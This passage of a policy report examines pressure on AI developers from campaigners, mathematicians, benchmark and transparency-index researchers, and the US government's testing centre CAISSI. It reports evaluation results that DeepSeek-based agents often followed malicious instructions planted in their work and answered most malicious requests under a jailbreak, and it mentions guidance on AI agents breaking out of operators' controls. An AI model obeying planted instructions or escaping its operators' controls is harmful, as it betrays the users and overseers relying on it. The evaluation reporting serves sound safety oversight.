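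Character.AI's ban took effect on time, and the Australian regulator eSafety lists it among the platform's current rules. However, 40 attorneys general told a bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. More than 2.1 million of its US accounts had a stated age under 18, according to court figures in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Those accounts don't prove the ban failed, since teenagers could keep using other features. The figure excludes children who entered a false birthday, the group the age checks were meant to find.

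The future of the ban now depends on the sale of Character.AI's app. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has agreed to sell the app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, subject to a court hearing due to start on 7 December. The buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The attorneys general also persuaded the court to appoint an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale (Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). Excluding children's accounts from the sale protects what they have already written, but it doesn't stop the new owner from letting other teenagers chat.

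### Did the campaigners cause the changes?

Character.AI gave two different explanations for its ban. Its announcement cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents (SiliconANGLE (2025)). In an interview reposted by CCStartup, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns and called the ban "the right thing to do". Futurism points out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research.

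Character.AI's silence about the lawsuits means little, because a company fighting wrongful-death claims has an obvious reason not to credit them. Its reference to regulators is more informative. The company was also still building its replacement service for teenagers when it announced the ban, which suggests that it had not planned the change long before. There is therefore strong evidence that outside pressure caused the ban, but it is much harder to say whose pressure it was, because the parents' suits prompted the state investigations, and two senators had announced a bill on the subject the day before the ban.

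Other companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that YouTube and Roblox limit how long young people can use them or what they can see. OpenAI also kept teenagers as users. Character.AI, which had faced chatbot lawsuits for longer than OpenAI, adopted the strictest rule by cutting off minors' access to its chatbots. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because long conversations with invented companions were Character.AI's whole business but only one use of ChatGPT.

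The evidence that the Raine lawsuit led to OpenAI's changes is moderate. Thubron describes them as a result of the lawsuit, and they followed it within weeks. But parental controls take time to build, so OpenAI may have started work on them before the family sued.

The campaigners probably also contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal, computing and staff costs (CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). Koebler (2026) emphasizes running costs in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. By the time of the bankruptcy, the company had settled the Setzer case and reached preliminary settlements with five families.

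### Who should have this kind of power?

The best argument for these campaigns is that they represent people a developer could otherwise ignore. Cranston did not have to use Sora to appear in its videos. Children can't vote, and they are badly placed to judge a product that may be harming them. Parents who have read their child's conversations with a chatbot also know things about it that its developer may have missed. Campaigns can also work faster than legislation, which may take years, because a company can change a default in days.

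But nobody elected these groups, and their power depends heavily on money and legal rights. OpenAI warned the studios and agencies before the launch, and Disney was able to negotiate a billion-dollar partnership. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA's staff, told NPR that rights holders can't realistically find every use of their material (MPR News (2025)). This is hardest for an illustrator working alone. The bereaved families had no comparable business to offer or withhold. They relied on lawyers whose organisations have wider aims, and on officials who must win elections. All of this affects which complaints reach a company, though it doesn't make the claims wrong.

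The changes also had drawbacks for other users. Fans lost some harmless videos along with the offensive ones, and about two million teenagers lost conversations that many of them presumably enjoyed and some may have found helpful. These losses would be easier to accept if the companies had published evidence of the harm they were preventing.

The case for restrictions is nonetheless much stronger for teenagers than for cartoon characters, because a child's death can't be reversed, unlike a studio's financial loss. It is harder to decide how far the restrictions should go. The Habibs want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe. Their son had used it occasionally for nearly three years before the conversations in their lawsuit, for help with homework, cameras and hiking routes.

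## Academic pressure: declarations, scorecards and benchmarks

The people who campaigned over Sora and teenage chatbots could sue or persuade officials to sue. Academics who object to a developer's conduct can rarely do either, and they spend too little on its products to matter as customers. Their influence comes mainly from their reputation. Developers like famous scientists to praise their models, and journalists and legislators ask those scientists whether a company's claims are true. Academics use that reputation to press developers by signing declarations, ranking companies on scorecards, and writing the benchmarks on which developers compete.

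### The mathematicians' declarations

In 2026 OpenAI and its rivals increasingly used famous unsolved problems to show what their models could do. The first big response was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which sixteen scholars published on 2 June. They ask mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, to publish in peer-reviewed outlets instead of relying on press releases, and to keep credit and responsibility for results with humans. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

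The Leiden declaration asks much less of companies. It concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and mainly calls for joint projects with industry to meet academic standards and leave participants free to speak openly about company policy. Michael Harris, who co-wrote it, told AFP that the main labs were using mathematics to attract investment (The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*).

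The dispute intensified on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach, but OpenAI denied this and said it had no access to their work (The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026)). He also said OpenAI had pressed him not to credit Alpöge, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

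Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) posted. They argue that solving a problem is only a means to understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that wants to show off its model needs only the solution, so it has no reason to wait for a proper write-up or to trace whose earlier work the model drew on. If solutions arrive faster than people can absorb them, the ideas may never reach anyone. The medallists therefore call the use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

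The medallists want companies, mathematicians and society to address the problem urgently, but they make no specific demand, so a developer that read the declaration in good faith would not know what to do differently. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

### The replies

Gowers (2026) agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematics is in crisis, but objects to ranking understanding above solutions. He writes that some mathematicians, including him, want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others want solutions mainly because they lead to understanding. He didn't want to tell the first group that their temperament is wrong. Gowers, a Fields medallist, discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

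*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have never fully understood, so a verified machine proof gives them another tool. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, finds it naive to complain that corporations have corporate goals. He adds that universities have rewarded the number of papers for decades and can hardly object when machines produce them efficiently. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), on the same blog, András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

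Nguyen is right that people can study a machine's proof just as they study a colleague's, but only if the company publishes something they can follow. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). Hansen thinks the code still contains a valid solution. But anyone who spent September working through the paper was studying a different argument from the one the computer checked, which supports the medallists' complaint about haste.

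### What OpenAI did next

After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, one of the 25 signatories. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results it had already obtained. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, put the number at more than 100 long-standing open problems.

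AGMAI collected over 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice eight days later in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest of the paper is a detailed guide for companies that continue to do so.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. It said that the group's recommendations had informed the release and that it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). Readers can compare the release with the advice using several reports, chiefly *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times), *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by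 its unreleased model* (Business Standard) and *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026).

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Refused |
| Publish results as soon as possible | Done within about two weeks of announcing them |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
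| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did not name the model or publish the full prompts |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
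| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AGMAI stressed its involvement was not an endorsement. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM's *Statements* (2026)). It complained that OpenAI was using the advisory group for legitimacy while ignoring its first request.

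### Did the declarations change anything?

There is moderate evidence that the medallists' declaration led to the advisory group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the group originally grew out of OpenAI's response to the declaration. He was well placed to know, though as a signatory he might overrate the declaration's effect. OpenAI said instead that the model's pace had surprised its own mathematicians. It had also published a statement in August on its responsibility to the mathematical community, which 24tv.ua's *Искусственный интеллект навсегда изменил математику* describes. So the company was already worried about its relations with mathematicians, and after Buckmaster's accusations it needed respectable advisers quickly.

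There is better evidence that the group's advice affected how OpenAI released the results in October. Companies prefer to publicize their models' successes, but OpenAI published the number of failures a week after AGMAI asked for it. It ignored other requests on the same list, which suggests that it went through the advice and took what it could accept. Mathematicians did not influence the decision to run the model on their problems.

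OpenAI's next big announcement, on 26 October, went worse. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but published almost nothing. Critics who had complained about hasty publication now complained about secrecy. OpenAI could have avoided both complaints by waiting to announce the result until it was ready to publish the proof. The committee accepted the proof in November, but its members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), wrote in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relied on.

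AGMAI had addressed its advice to any AI company, so Anthropic's conduct can usefully be compared with OpenAI's. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the code was valid, so Anthropic did better on verification than OpenAI had in October. But nobody can learn mathematics by reading that much code, and the race that the medallists had wanted to stop was clearly continuing.

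The companies also disagree about whose name belongs on a proof. Under the Leiden rule, only humans can be authors, because only they can take responsibility for mistakes. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author ("What does authorship mean in the age of AI?", Quanta Magazine, November 2026). The 722 manuscripts named no individual authors (Revue21, *Maths et IA*, 2026). Alpöge put his own name on the Riemann proof but wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line" (thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

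Neither practice follows the declaration, though following it would not have been easy. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model produced most of the October results from a single prompt. Naming the employee who typed it would have met the wording of the Leiden rule but misled readers about who did the work. Without a named author, however, no particular person has to answer for the sign error or explain the proof at a seminar. AGMAI's more realistic advice is to keep the traditional rules for papers that some mathematician fully understands and make the company responsible for the rest.

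### Scorecards: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike a declaration of what its signatories dislike, a scorecard can show which company is worst. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. It measures how much a developer discloses about its main model and the business around it. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, was later one of the lead writers of the California report on frontier AI policy.

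The researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators. About a third concern what goes into a model, such as its training data, the wages of the people who labelled it, and the energy used. Another third concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The rest concern what happens after release, such as the usage policy and how many people the model affects. A developer gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. In the first edition, two researchers independently scored each developer from public documents, settled their disagreements, and let the developer contest its score before publication.

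| Edition | Developers | Where the information came from | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the developers wrote for the index | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Developers' reports, or the researchers' own search where a company sent none | 40 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

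The three means are not directly comparable because the group of companies changed each time, and in 2025 the researchers rewrote many indicators and made them more demanding. Six developers appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their mean score rose from 36 to 54, then fell to 43. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, which is hard to attribute to stricter indicators alone, since Anthropic lost only five points in the same period.

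The researchers' best evidence of influence comes from 2024, when they asked each developer for a report covering all 100 indicators. On average, a developer's reply included previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. The companies wrote these replies for the index, so the new disclosures resulted from the request. The researchers could much less easily claim credit for what developers published on their own initiative, because customers, journalists and the drafters of the EU's AI Act were asking for similar information at the time.

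The index seems to have prompted disclosure without making it routine. "The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" suggests that the big frontier developers are content with a middling score, which spares them embarrassment and requires little work. IBM sells to cautious corporate customers and has more to gain from a high score. Even a perfect score would show only that a company had been open. A developer can earn the point for energy use by disclosing the figure, however high, and the index does not require it to change the model.

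### How a benchmark becomes a training target

Benchmarks affect models more directly than the other two methods, often without their designers intending it. Suppose researchers publish a test of 1,000 mathematics questions. Customers start comparing models by their scores, so developers want higher scores. The questions may get into the training data by accident because people copy them online. A developer can also legitimately train a model on thousands of similar questions, or make several versions and release the one that scores best. In each case, the score rises faster than the ability it was meant to measure.

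Researchers can detect this by writing a new test of the same difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The frontier models showed little or no drop, so memorising test questions explains only a small part of their progress.

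Mathematics is an especially attractive target for AI developers because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, as Alper and colleagues explain in the Leiden Declaration. A developer can therefore generate huge numbers of problems and reward the model for each correct proof. Tests in most other subjects need a human marker or an answer key. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks.

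### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed study of how developers compete on a benchmark examines Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began as an academic project at Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Each model's score is based on these votes. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer it about 64% of the time.

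*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the operators let some companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Testing many versions of a model can raise a developer's score in two ways. The first is luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 20 points better than it is. The second is adjustment to the voters. If the versions differ, the developer learns which style of answer Arena visitors like, and can pick or train a model to suit them.

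The researchers tested both effects. They entered two copies of one model under different names, and the copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them. They also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did no better on a standard test of general knowledge. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

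The operators replied that the study contained factual errors and undercounted open models. They said they had published their policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. They also argued that the effect of luck is small and fades after release, as new votes replace the early ones. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but not to the problem of adjusting models to suit voters, because new visitors will like the same style of answer as the old ones. Several authors of the study, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, although others came from universities.

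The study appeared at the end of April 2025, too late to have caused the clearest change in the rules. In early April Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which took second place. After users noticed that this was not the model Meta had released, the operators tightened their rules and tested the public version, which came about thirtieth. Private testing continued. In August Google tried out an image model on the site under the name "nano-banana" and got weeks of free publicity from people guessing who had made it.

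The leaderboard's founders have turned it from an academic project into a company, which raised $100 million in May 2025 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, which also helps to fund the super PAC Leading the Future. Another round in January 2026 valued the company at $1.7 billion. It now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Singh and colleagues made private testing widely known, but there is little sign that they ended it.

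### Money and access from the companies

Developers also influence academics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. That probably understates the companies' role, since authors don't always declare support and many work for a company.

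The gap between universities and companies in staff and computing power is larger. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to companies. A university group that wants to study a frontier model therefore usually needs permission or computing credits from the developer, or both. In March 2025 OpenAI promised fifteen institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models. Although this is a small sum for OpenAI, it is a lot of money for a laboratory that has just lost a government grant.

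Some academics also work in the AI industry. Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre behind the transparency index, co-founded the AI company Together. Buckmaster's collaborator on Navier–Stokes worked for Anthropic, so a dispute over priority that might have stayed between academics became part of a commercial contest. About 40 leading mathematicians met off the record at OpenAI's offices in 2026 to discuss the future of their profession, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*.

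None of this shows that the companies have bought their critics' silence. Terence Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before he signed the medallists' declaration. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes his growing alarm at the companies' race. His signature arguably counted for more because nobody could call him hostile to AI. But industry ties can keep people out of a debate. When 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society wrote to its president on 16 September about the existential risk from AI, Tao was the letter's best-known supporter but was not eligible to sign it because of his work with AI companies (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). The rule protected the letter from the charge of self-interest.

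The effect on what academics study is probably more important than the effect on what they say. A researcher who depends on a developer for access can criticise the company's publicity fairly safely, but may hesitate to start a project that the company could end by closing an account. Projects that academics never proposed are hard to count. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech in September after researchers there criticised it. OpenAI may have been conceding to people who didn't want the money, or the money may have come with conditions.

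Members of the Association for Human Mathematics avoid the problem by refusing to work with the companies, but they give up the chance to examine an unreleased model or to advise on how its results appear. AGMAI's members kept that chance and accepted some confidentiality in return. They want AI developers to pay for the work of understanding machine proofs, which would bring more company money into mathematics. To limit the companies' control, they want existing non-profit institutions to decide who receives the money, though each developer would still decide how much to give and when to stop.

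## The US government's testing centre: evaluator and part of the executive

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, gives the US government better access to unreleased models than most universities have. But the centre belongs to an administration that has forced one frontier model offline and asked a developer to limit the release of another. Outside measurements broadly support the centre's published results, but those results mostly concern Chinese models, and White House officials have taken increasing control over the centre's staff and publications.

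### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

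Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons. It assesses the systems of "adversary" countries, looks for hidden backdoors in them and follows the international competition. It is also supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The office that tests American models for serious flaws therefore also has to help their developers abroad.

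By May 2026 five developers had signed voluntary testing agreements with the centre. It had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No law obliges the companies or the rest of the government to act on what the testers find.

Congress gives the centre about $10 million a year. A $10 million federal loan spread over two years brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. With so little money, the centre relies partly on companies for its tests. In October Scale AI, which sells AI testing to governments and businesses, published a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*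 reports that the government chose the subject.

### Directors and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House forced him out four days later, which some officials attributed to its feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. When the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) appeared on 8 November, the centre still had only an acting director, the head of NIST.

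White House officials also intervened in what the centre published. In May they told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, days after President Trump signed the executive order on AI and cybersecurity, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. The fullest account is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Its sources say some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others in the administration were annoyed because the order seemed to give CAISI's work to a new group.

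OpenAI sided with CAISI and publicly asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. The company praised the centre's technical skill, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester it knew over security officials who might delay its launches.

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report in The Information. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Their offices are the two that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so the centre's officials would report to people who also press developers about launches.

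In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the same arrangement or an early form of it. Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about hacking or biological weapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or softened to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the AP that officials should explain such decisions publicly but were not doing so.

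Others think a closer connection to the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The events of June support this argument. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer found that the centre's work had little effect on the decision.

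The critics have the stronger case about the White House's methods. Congress could debate a formal transfer, fund it and question the new head. An informal reporting line leaves the Commerce Department responsible on paper while other officials give the instructions. The public evidence doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result. The evidence that officials have controlled publication is much better, because several people described the June instruction and anyone could see that the announcement was missing. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

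### What the centre still publishes

The centre continued to publish some research after the June instruction, so the Associated Press's statement that it had stopped was too broad. NIST lists three assessments released since then, all of Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 later. In October the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of their operators' controls (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). By early December the centre was inviting comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, according to NIST.

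The centre no longer publishes separate assessments of American models. The last ones on NIST's list are two pre-release tests it ran with its British counterpart under President Biden. The gap therefore began before the June instruction, and the centre has continued testing in private. It still publishes some American scores because it needs them for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for instance, shows how well Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview can attack a web browser's code.

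### The tests of Chinese models

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | The best Chinese model so far, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at software tasks |
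| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with the UK | The American models best at hacking | Completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, against 28.5 |

The first report covered security and censorship as well as ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American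 models did. In the second report, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

From May 2026 the centre also expressed the difference between models in months. It uses a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

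σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measures the lag by finding when the best American models were at V4 Pro's level, which was about eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

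According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. The two estimates differ largely because they use different tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 at mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench's questions, as it might have on those in public tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

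### Are the measurements right?

In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) raised a technical objection to the first report. They found that several of CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the developer's own, but that its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, differed widely. CAISI has since acknowledged in its reports that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are its instructions to the model, the software around the model and the limit on how much text the model may produce. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI kept the software and text limits the same for every model, so a low score doesn't by itself show bias against DeepSeek, though an identical set-up can still suit one company's models better than another's.

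The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that a political agenda lies behind the V4 Pro report. It notes that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. Other measurements support CAISI's estimate of the gap's size better than its widening trend. The research group Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months on average, ranging from four to 14, so CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to the average. But Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

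The UK's AI Security Institute has tested two of the same models on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks, the same lag that CAISI found for hacking, and almost seven months behind in simulated network attacks. Overall, the institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The result covers only one skill, but it is a good reason to doubt that Chinese models were falling further behind in every field.

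The comparisons of safeguards need more caution. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on. It ran the Chinese model from downloaded weights, without any filters that its developer, Z.ai, may add on its own service. CAISI discloses this and warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, but it provides little evidence about the risks for a customer who uses it through Z.ai.

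### Where the tests meet trade policy

Lutnick, whose department both promotes and restricts American exports, announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests showed that DeepSeek was behind the American models and much easier to hijack. They can't show that foreign AI is dangerous in general, a category that includes GPT-5 for users outside the United States.

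NIST also claimed in its announcement that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this claim on one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Seven months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI published this result even though it was awkward for anyone selling American AI, and that is a good sign of honest testing.

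Almost any finding CAISI makes about China helps somebody in Washington, because a small gap is an argument against delaying American models and a large one supports the claim that America dominates. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "right up there with GPT 5.5" and argued that the US couldn't afford to slow its companies down (Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026)). A few weeks later, CAISI's report placed the model level with GPT-5.2. It scored 42% on PortBench, barely half of GPT-5.5's score. The report also found that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

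Politics has had a clearer influence on which models the centre writes about. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and NIST says the DeepSeek report responded to that instruction. The reports also contain commercial information unrelated to safety, such as download figures and, for Z.ai, revenue and stock-market value. Such information could be useful in trade negotiations. Semafor reported in August, citing Reuters, that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side in the AI competition with China.

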